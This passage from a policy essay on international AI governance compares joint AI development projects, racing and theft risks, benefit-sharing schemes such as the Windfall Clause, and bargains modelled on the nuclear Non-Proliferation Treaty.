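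The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It refused to give up its veto because the United States could count on a majority in the UN. It also did not want foreigners inspecting and managing Soviet industry, and it was secretly building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. A UN commission approved the plan ten to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Historians still disagree about whether either government would have accepted a workable compromise.

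The order of steps would be just as hard to agree on for AI. The leading state would want to keep its best models until it could verify that the others had stopped, and the others would have to stop before they had caught up. China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946. That could make an equal halt easier to accept, but it also gives China more reason to think it can win the race.

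### Comparing the budgets

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This comes to nearly $2 billion a day. At about $1.08 to the euro, the joint projects compare as follows:

| Project | Approximate cost | How long the four companies would take to spend it |
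|---|---|---|
| EFAI's starting resources | €1 billion | 13 hours |
| One year of CERN | 1.3 billion Swiss francs | 18 hours |
| Building ITER | €20 billion | 11 days |
| CERN for AI, first three years | €30–35 billion | 16–19 days |

A public laboratory on any of these budgets could not build data centres on the companies' scale or serve as many customers, but it might still be able to train an advanced model. The $725 billion is the combined spending of four companies, and most of it pays for computers that serve customers. Some of it pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that frontier training will require a budget in the billions from 2027. CERN for AI would have that much, but EFAI would not.

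Rising costs are a bigger problem than the present gap. The Centre says the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that costs €1 billion today would have a successor costing about €43 billion in three years. A laboratory with a fixed budget would soon fall behind even if it started at the frontier. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would find it easy to put so much into one project. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that money is not decisive, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that succeeded with relatively few resources.

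Governments could probably afford to spend more, but the obstacle is getting them to agree to it. CERN for AI would cost €10–12 billion a year for its first three years, which is less than 0.1 percent of the EU's annual economic output.

An exclusive project would forbid companies' most advanced work, so it would not have to outspend them. But those companies would already have bought the computers and have strong reasons to oppose the ban.

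### Whether joint development ends a race

Developers rush partly because each fears that another will build advanced AI first. If they all worked on one project, they would have nobody to race and could spend more time on safety. This would work only if the main competitors join, cannot run secret projects, and trust the way members divide control.

EFAI and CERN for AI do not meet the membership condition because they include neither the United States nor China. Forethought's consortium would mostly unite existing allies, including the United States but probably not China, at least initially. Forethought argues that this would still help, because pooling resources would give the allies a longer lead. If a safety problem took six months to solve, a consortium nine months ahead could stop to solve it and still be ahead, while one only three months ahead could not. However, a rival that saw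 the allies pulling away might race harder or try to steal their work. Forethought acknowledges that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

The race in satellite communications ended without every country joining Intelsat. The Soviet Union started a rival network in 1971, but it stayed small because the United States was already far ahead.

Secret projects are a particular problem for a limit as low as MAGIC's. A modern AI chip can perform very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A government could hide 1,000 chips far more easily than a large data centre. By the same estimate, the computing time that seven European states plan to give EFAI each year would be enough to reach the limit about 140 times.

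A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would allow more powerful models outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that members would have to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. Verification would therefore become harder every year.

Detection would also have to be very reliable. If a state valued winning the race at 100 and would lose 20 if caught, it could expect to gain by cheating unless the chance of being caught was above 83 percent.

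Trust in the division of control may be the hardest condition to meet. Under Forethought's rules, the other founders would have to accept that the United States could decide most matters alone, and the United States would have to accept that foreign leaders could switch off data centres on its territory. Members that doubted the arrangement would want a national programme in reserve. These programmes would make other members more suspicious, and members would start racing each other again within the project.

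No existing proposal clearly meets all three conditions. A joint project could still slow a race among its members, which matters most if the members include the leading developers.

### Rivalry, power and theft

A joint project that does not absorb its rivals may become one more competitor. European leaders have encouraged this view. At the Paris meeting where EFAI began, President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's place in AI that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

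Supporters reply that Europe wants independence more than victory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that countries between the two AI superpowers could protect their sovereignty and gain influence over global rules by building AI together. The Centre for Future Generations adds that a non-profit laboratory would face no commercial pressure to release models early. But the same text urges Europe to act now or miss its chance, and that kind of pressure drives a race. EFAI's small budget makes the worry less urgent for now, though EFAI could still speed up the leaders by publishing a method that they then applied on much larger computers.

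A project that absorbed its rivals would raise the worry that too few people would hold too much power. Its managers could shape what the models refuse to do and which countries get to use them. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main reservations, along with bureaucracy and slower innovation. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

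Forethought answers that the alternative may be worse. If one government or company would otherwise build AGI alone, a coalition at least adds people who can refuse to go along. Governments that fear one another also have a reason to insist on checks. This is a good argument against a purely American state project, but a weaker one against well-regulated private companies, because several can compete and customers can leave.

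The remaining worry is theft, because citizens of many countries would work at a joint laboratory that holds the most valuable models. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it might be impossible to stop the technology from spreading beyond such a project. Hausenloy and colleagues respond to this concern by citing the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept its purpose secret from the public between 1942 and 1946. However, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

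Forethought thinks one project would find it easier to protect its model weights than many companies would. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of having a model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A single joint laboratory would be safer even if its risk were twice that of each company, at 10 percent. But if the companies carried on alongside it, the laboratory would be a sixth target, and the total risk would rise to about 30 percent. Joint development therefore reduces the risk of theft only if it replaces other projects, and in that case a single theft would expose the most powerful model in the world.

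## What can be shared: income, access and capacity

Few countries could afford a large share in a joint AI laboratory. Benefit sharing would instead give states or people who do not control advanced AI some of the income from it, access to it, or the capacity to build and apply it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options by stage of production: the resources that developers need, the finished systems, and the profits.

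A country can receive income, access or capacity without getting the other two. Imagine a country of 20 million people where 35 percent are online and AI systems handle the main language badly. Both features are realistic. About 65 percent of people in the least developed countries are offline, according to figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, reported in WAM's *Global AI market to hit $4.8 trillion by 2033* (2026). Leading speech-recognition systems had error rates below 6 percent in English but above 60 percent in Yoruba, a major West African language, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026).

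Suppose the country receives $200 million a year from AI profits abroad, or $10 per person. Its government could use the money to hire teachers or build clinics. If it spent all of it on chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month, it could cover about 4 percent of the population, and the chatbot would still work badly in the local language.

If a foreign company instead offered everyone free use of its chatbot, only the 7 million people who are online could use it. The company would keep any profits and could end the offer.

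Finally, if donors built a computing centre and trained 500 engineers, the engineers could adapt a model to the local language, but this would take time, and the country would have to pay for electricity and repairs. Some engineers would also leave for better-paid jobs. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

| What others share | How they can share it | Who gains first | What may still be missing |
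|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Company pledges, taxes spent as aid, dividends from publicly owned shares | Whoever receives the money | Skills, and systems that suit the country |
| Use of AI systems | Subsidies, lower prices, open model weights | People with a device, a connection and a well-served language | Profits and control over supply |
| Capacity | Shared computing, training, datasets | Local developers | Quick help for everyone else |

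Money is the most flexible of the three, since the recipient can use it to buy access or capacity. But even with money, a recipient cannot quickly hire experienced engineers or buy chips that a foreign government refuses to export.

### Income and the Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing income is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise now to give away part of any extremely large profits they make later. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests rates that rise in bands, like income tax, with the bands set by a company's profits as a share of world output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on the part between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

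A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would owe:

| Part of its profits | Size, as a share of world output | Rate | Amount owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 2% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total | 2% | | 0.209% |

If world output were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion in profits and give away 10.45 percent of them, or about $251 billion. That is more than rich governments spent on official aid in 2024. The money would come to about $31 for each person alive, or about $360 if it went only to the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, which is about a dollar a day for a year.

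A company might sign because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimated that the promise would cost it about $650 million today, after allowing for that chance and the long wait. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American company law would allow the promise, because courts judge a donation by what managers could expect when they agreed to it. The argument weakens as the profits become more likely, since at a 20 percent chance the same promise would cost about $13 billion.

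The rates would also raise much less if several companies shared the windfall instead of one company capturing most of it. If two companies each earned 1 percent of world output, they would owe 0.018 percent between them, less than a tenth of what one company earning the same total would owe. A company could reduce its bill by splitting itself up, unless the contract counted the parts together. It could also hold down its profits by spending its revenue on data centres. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that firms might use loopholes or accounting tricks, and say careful contracts could solve only part of the problem.

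They also concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. Elected governments would then decide how to spend the money, and companies could not opt out. But a tax normally pays for services in the country that collects it, while the Clause could send money anywhere. Governments could pass on some of the revenue as aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. They also describe a public body that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, without depending on their generosity.

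OpenAI came closest to trying something like the Clause. It originally capped investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The non-profit can still grow rich if OpenAI does, but the promise changed once profits above the cap began to look plausible, which is when the Clause is meant to hold.

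### Use of AI systems

The simplest way to share access is to subsidize it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI began selling a plan in India for under $5 a month in August 2025, so some of this discounting is happening for commercial reasons.

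If a model's weights are open, a university can adapt it to local needs without asking the developer. The model is free, but the university still has to pay for the computers that run it. The developer cannot recall the weights if the model proves dangerous.

Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative to arrange access. It would be a partnership between governments and companies, funded by its members and by development programmes. It could buy access to existing systems, pay developers to adapt them, or build its own. Local businesses, charities and governments would help it work out what people need.

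The Collaborative is meant to make up for unsuitable products, high prices and restrictions on access. Companies that fear being copied may limit how closely outsiders can work with their models, which prevents local developers from adapting them. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the Collaborative could offer access as an incentive to accept safety rules.

One tool borrowed from Gavi is the advance market commitment. A fund could promise up to $20 million to the first company whose speech recognition has an error rate below 10 percent in a neglected language, paid at $2 for each of the first 10 million users. The company would know it had a market, and the fund would pay nothing if the product failed or nobody used it. An independent tester would have to check the product, because the company could otherwise choose easy recordings.

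Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would bring much benefit. People also need education, infrastructure and local firms that can turn a model into something useful, and providing all this would be expensive. They leave open whether a Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development.

### Computing power, data and skills

Computing power is the scarcest part of capacity. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to findings from the UN's scientific panel on AI that Dickinson summarises in *AI explained*. Many developing countries therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt.

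Donors could fund a shared computing centre and let developers from poorer countries apply for time on it. They could also pay for credits on commercial cloud services, so recipients wouldn't have to buy machines that soon become outdated. Donors can adjust these credits as needs change, but can also cancel them. Dennis and colleagues think it would be much harder to help a country start making advanced chips. The country might be able to assemble and package chips or run data centres, especially if it already has some related industry.

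Training funds can support university courses, research grants and professional programmes. They may also need to pay for jobs at home so that trained people don't move abroad. Data is cheaper to share, since many developers can use the same dataset. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, ran a project called Aya that collected and published text in dozens of neglected languages. Data can also be shared through a data trust, which licenses people's data to developers and gives those people part of the revenue.

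These resources are of little use separately. A computing centre sits idle without engineers, and engineers cannot adapt a model to their language without data. Funders would therefore have to coordinate, or find out which resource a country lacks most and pay for that first.

Countries can build AI capacity without training frontier models. UNCTAD thinks most developing countries should start by adapting existing or open models. The UN panel reached a similar view in a brief of November 2026, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found documented benefits from AI tools built for specific tasks in health and agriculture, but also found that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Tests written with native speakers cost far less than a data centre and would let a country find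 such faults before its hospitals or schools rely on a system.

### Reasons from development and justice

At the present rate of progress, about 590 million people will still live in extreme poverty in 2030. The development argument is that AI might help some of them by improving farming, health care and public services. Estimates of the gain vary widely. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise Sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. The World Bank suggested that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade.

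Both institutions attached conditions to their forecasts. The World Bank's depends on countries quickly closing gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. Closing these gaps would raise incomes even without AI, so the forecasts support spending on basic infrastructure and skills at least as much as spending on AI.

AI could also make some countries poorer. Many developing economies rely on cheap labour to win work from abroad, and companies may automate that work. A country could lose call-centre jobs to an AI system that nobody there uses. Free access to the system would not replace the lost wages, though shared income might.

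Arguments from justice do not depend on how much AI helps the poor. One is that AI companies profit from other people's work. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that generative AI draws its value from data produced by centuries of human effort, and that sharing profits would acknowledge this. But contributions were unequal. More than 90 percent of the data used to train early large language models came from English-language sources, according to the Gates Foundation figures in Gulf News. If companies paid people in proportion to the data they contributed, most of the money would go to rich countries.

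Another argument, from O'Keefe and colleagues, is that all of humanity will have borne the risks of developing AI, so a few owners should not keep all the gains. By this reasoning, a farmer in Malawi has as strong a claim as an American novelist, because an AI disaster could harm both. This supports equal payments to everyone better than the argument for paying people for their data does. But the argument from risk depends on how large the risks are, and many technologies expose foreigners to some danger without giving them a claim on the profits.

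Governments of developing countries often emphasise control rather than money. At a Security Council session in September 2026, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries could not be "reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. A cash transfer would not address this complaint, but helping these countries build their own capacity and giving them a say in the rules would, at least partly.

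### Money and promises in late 2026

The UN has a plan for financing AI capacity-building but has apparently not yet raised the money. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to pay for it. He set out options in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

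In a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. It is also less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. By late November, there was no public sign that anyone had paid into the fund.

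The summit's declaration was voluntary and did not create a fund. The largest sum for poorer countries came from Microsoft, which said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the global South by 2030, much of it in infrastructure that would earn the company money.

China has created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) through an agreement that representatives of 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the global South. Xinhua's reports do not mention a budget, so it is still unknown whether WAICO can deliver anything. Xi separately promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training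 and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about 38 places.

The United States now concentrates on exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. The government can support the sales with loans and guarantees. That month, the United States also closed its main aid agency, USAID.

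| Programme | Amount | Aid or commerce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | Aid | Target set in 2026 |
| British, Canadian, American and Gates Foundation programme for Africa | £80 million | Aid | Committed in 2023 |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Mostly aid | Pledged in 2024 |
| Chinese training | 5,000 places | Aid | Promised in 2026 |
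| US Export-Import Bank financing for AI purchases | Nearly $8 million | Commerce | Authorised from 2020 to 2023 |
| Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, in Kenya | $1 billion | Commerce | Announced in 2024 |

These are promises and authorisations. Much less is public about what recipients have received.

Adding the aid and commerce together would exaggerate how much anyone is giving away. A grant costs the donor its full value, while an investor expects the money back with a profit. A loan below the market rate is partly aid. Suppose a bank lends a country $100 million for ten years at 3 percent interest when the market rate is 8 percent. The country saves $5 million a year, and ten years of those savings are worth about $34 million today. Only that $34 million is aid, although the bank might announce the full $100 million.

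Commerce can help more people than aid does. A profitable data centre may stay open after a grant would have run out. But its owner will put it where customers can pay, so a government trying to reach people who cannot pay should not count it as a substitute for aid.

### What Gavi achieved

Gavi has bought vaccines for poor countries for 25 years, while no pooled fund for AI has operated long enough for its results to be judged. By its own count, Gavi has helped vaccinate more than 1.2 billion children. In the countries it supports, the share of children who received three doses of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from about 60 percent in 2000 to about 80 percent in the early 2020s. Some of this increase would have happened anyway, as incomes and health services improved.

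Gavi's effect on prices is easier to see. A combined vaccine against five diseases cost about $3.50 a dose in the early 2000s and less than $1 by 2017. Gavi's large, predictable orders attracted new manufacturers, mostly from India, who competed with one another. An AI fund could bargain in the same way, although competition is already lowering the price of using AI.

Pooled buying worked much worse when rich countries wanted the same product. Gavi helped run COVAX, a scheme to share COVID-19 vaccines, which aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered fewer than half on time. Wealthy governments had ordered first, and India, home to COVAX's main supplier, restricted exports during its own outbreak. An AI fund that had to buy the newest chips during a shortage could face the same problem.

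Vaccines are also easier to deliver than AI, because a dose works in much the same way whatever the local language, while an AI tool needs local adaptation and constant updates. Gavi still sought $11.9 billion for its next five years in June 2025, and raised a little over $9 billion. The UN's $3 billion would fund Gavi for about 18 months.

### Cheap markets, dependence and local elites

The argument against all these programmes is that AI is spreading without them. People in more than 150 countries downloaded Meta's open model Llama 2, and the price of using leading models has fallen quickly. Most people can benefit from AI without building it. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread through markets from deliberate sharing.

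Markets already offer cheap chatbots to people who are online and speak a major language, so subsidising chatbots for them is hard to justify. Markets have done less for everyone else. Speech recognition still works badly in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, and companies have even less reason to serve smaller languages. Low prices also do not help people without electricity. They do not distribute profits either, so they hardly affect the argument for sharing income.

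Sharing can also make recipients dependent. If a health ministry builds its appointment system on free cloud services and the supplier later raises the price or leaves, the ministry may be worse off than if it had built something simpler. Governments can also withdraw support, as the United States did in June 2025 when it announced that it would stop funding Gavi, which it had supported from the beginning. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier may forbid recipients to build competing models or use another company's cloud.

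How dependent a country becomes varies with what it receives. A supplier can cut off access to a chatbot almost immediately, but nobody can take back downloaded model weights or an engineer's training. To reduce dependence, a recipient could insist on being able to move its data and switch suppliers, and donors could pay several years in advance. Refusing help would not necessarily make a country independent, because its citizens would probably use foreign systems anyway.

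Help can also fail to reach the people it is meant for. A government may spend AI income on its supporters, or put a computing centre in the capital. In one study of Sub-Saharan Africa, 47 percent of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12 percent in rural areas. Free AI for a whole country could therefore mostly benefit people who are already better off.

Donors could bypass governments by sending cash directly to people's phones, but cash for individuals cannot build a power grid, and large payments decided abroad would weaken a government's control over its own economy. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria tries to manage the risk of misuse with independent auditors who publish their findings. Around 2010 they reported that about $34 million of the roughly $13 billion the Fund had paid out had been misused, though they had examined only a small part of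 the spending. Germany and Sweden suspended their contributions after newspapers reported the findings. The audits protected the money, but they also gave donors a reason to stop giving that they would not have had if the Fund had never looked for theft.

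## Sharing benefits in return for accepting limits

Under some proposals, states that promised not to pursue a dangerous kind of AI would receive some of the benefits of safer kinds, and would lose them if they broke the promise. Supporters usually take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force for more than fifty years.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them, and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, Article IV provides for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful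 nuclear energy.

The first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), by the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed only on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other states objected to a permanent division between those that had the bomb and those that did not. The superpowers needed these states' signatures because American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. Negotiators added the articles on peaceful technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

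Historians disagree about whether this was a trade. Dane Swango argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that signed, and points out that it shared nuclear technology with some that did not sign. Stafford and Trager reply that the treaty's promise was still essential for winning over the states that had to give up the option of building a bomb. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the trade became more explicit after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements.

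The IAEA delivers part of the benefit through its technical cooperation programme, which trains staff and supplies equipment for work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and energy planning. Members fund it with voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year. Any IAEA member can apply, including India and Pakistan, which never signed the NPT, so the programme is not strictly a reward for joining the treaty.

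A country that can enrich uranium for its reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so other governments would prefer it to buy fuel abroad. But a country that depends on foreign fuel may worry that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. Since 2019 the IAEA has therefore kept a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, a reserve of low-enriched uranium about large enough to fill one large reactor. A member whose supply has failed can buy from it at the market price, without having to give up enrichment, if it accepts inspection of all its nuclear material and has no unresolved breach.

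Donors gave the bank $150 million in advance, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. No state is known to have used it. It could still succeed by reassuring countries that they do not need their own enrichment plants, but it is hard to tell whether the bank has changed any government's decision.

### When a deal leaves both sides better off

Suppose a leading state wants a trailing state to stop developing a dangerous kind of AI. By stopping, the trailing state would lose 6 units of benefit in income and military power and gain 4 in safety. This is a net loss of 2, so it will agree only if the leader gives it benefits worth at least 2. The leader gains 10 from the trailing state's restraint, so it can provide those benefits and still be better off.

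What the leader shares may also put it at risk, for example if the recipient turns civilian technology to military use. Let T be the size of the transfer and R the cost to the leader of the added risk. Both sides are at least as well off with the deal as without it when

T ≥ 2 and T + R ≤ 10.

A deal is therefore possible only if R is 8 or less. The table gives invented values of R for four things the leader might share.

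| What the leader shares | Cost of the added risk (R) | Transfers both sides would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 2 to 9.5 |
| Use of a model on the leader's computers | 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Knowledge of how to build civilian AI | 6 | 2 to 4 |
| The weights of the leader's best model | 9 | None |

Sharing income leaves the most room for a deal because it does not transfer knowledge of how to build AI. It still carries some risk, since a government that receives money for schools can move its own school budget to a secret AI project. Sharing technology has the advantage that technology costs little to copy. If a transfer worth 2 to the recipient costs the leader only 0.5, the leader can accept an added risk of up to 9.5.

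The leader's gain of 10 depends on the trailing state being able to compete. The leader gains almost nothing when a country with no AI developers and few chips promises not to race, so it has little reason to share benefits with that country. Such a bargain favours states that pose a threat, and the poorest states would still depend on aid.

### Why sharing technology may work better than paying

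Money looks like the better offer in this example of a single exchange, but Stafford and Trager studied agreements that have to last. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to do AI research, which costs money. It may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting benefit and the other a lasting loss.

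Under the agreement, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the trailing state one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently. The trailing state receives tested technology without paying for research, the leader reaches transformative AI first, and both face fewer accidents.

Paying the trailing state instead of sharing discoveries with it can fail because the leader keeps advancing while the trailing state stands still. Eventually the trailing state is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The trailing state can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment fails too, because the recipient can take the money and keep racing. Sharing discoveries keeps the trailing state close enough to resume the race if the leader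 breaks its word.

Whether the agreement holds depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a trailing state that is far enough behind will stop competing, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth a great deal, both states will race whatever the gap between them. At values in between, an agreement may be possible only when the gap is moderate, because a trailing state that is very close thinks it can win and a leader that is very far ahead does not need a deal. The stakes of transformative AI must also be high, or the leader will not give anything up to avoid a race. Each discovery must also have only a small chance of being the breakthrough, so that the agreement can be expected to last.

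In one of the paper's numerical examples, the agreement works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The trailing state prefers to race if the lead is one discovery, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race to a quarter of its original level, the leader refused to share regardless of the size of its lead.

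Nobody knows how many such "discoveries" separate the United States from China, and the paper leaves open how to measure them. It suggests that the leader might simply hand over all its research up to a certain date. The paper's qualitative result is more useful. A leader that pulls far ahead may become less willing to share, so waiting for a clear winner could make a bargain harder to reach.

Agreements in the model do not always require perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tried one version in which the trailing state could do research in secret, and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries. Agreements survived in both under some conditions, for instance when accidents were damaging enough to deter secret research. But in each version only one side could hide its work, and they expect real agreements would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating. They also found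 cases in which payments worked but technology sharing did not.

The model assumes that technology the leader has already tested causes no accidents in the recipient's hands. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a trailing state avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Helping it catch up could remove that restraint.

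### Whether civilian help spread nuclear weapons

Nuclear history offers some evidence on how much sharing can add to risk. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Brown and Kaplow found a similar link for IAEA technical cooperation projects related to producing and processing nuclear fuel.

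Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He compared countries from 1954 to 2000, counting each country in each year as one observation. The numbers of weapons programmes below are calculated from the rates he reports.

| Situation in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Annual rate |
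|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than others. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with either kind started programmes two and a half times as often as countries with neither. But that result is based on only four cases, and one of them is Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began.

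Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of an energy programme with different controls for wealth, industry and political circumstances. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of the models, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, having a reactor in operation or under construction was associated with 40 percent higher odds of seeking weapons, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

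Miller also compared the 17 countries that had sought nuclear weapons since 1954. Four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. Counting North Korea, which is hard to classify, in the first group changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven. Miller acknowledges that these tests could miss a real effect of moderate size because so few countries have tried to build a bomb.

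The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those on training and research reactors, while Miller counted power stations. In a later version of Fuhrmann's data, more than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Some of the association may also arise because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help.

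Miller attributes his result to the supervision and dependence that come with nuclear power. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and a country that imports fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power stations, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Enrichment plants, by contrast, reduce this dependence. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to five countries, all of which said they wanted it for energy.

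This suggests that technology that needs continuing supplies is safer to share than technology that makes the recipient self-sufficient. A hosted AI system is like imported fuel in this respect, while model weights are more like an enrichment plant. But supervising what a country receives does not reveal what it builds separately. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq and expected that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to build a bomb. Iraq later pursued enrichment in secret and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War stopped it.

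The overall record is also mixed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit this partly to the NPT and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the regime failed to stop several countries but considers it one of the world's last sources of stability.

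### Virus samples in return for vaccines

In the health version of the bargain, poorer states supply virus samples instead of accepting limits. Vaccine makers need these samples, and new viruses often appear first in countries that cannot afford the resulting vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which was suffering deadly outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu, said it had stopped sending samples to the WHO's laboratories. It objected that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to buy.

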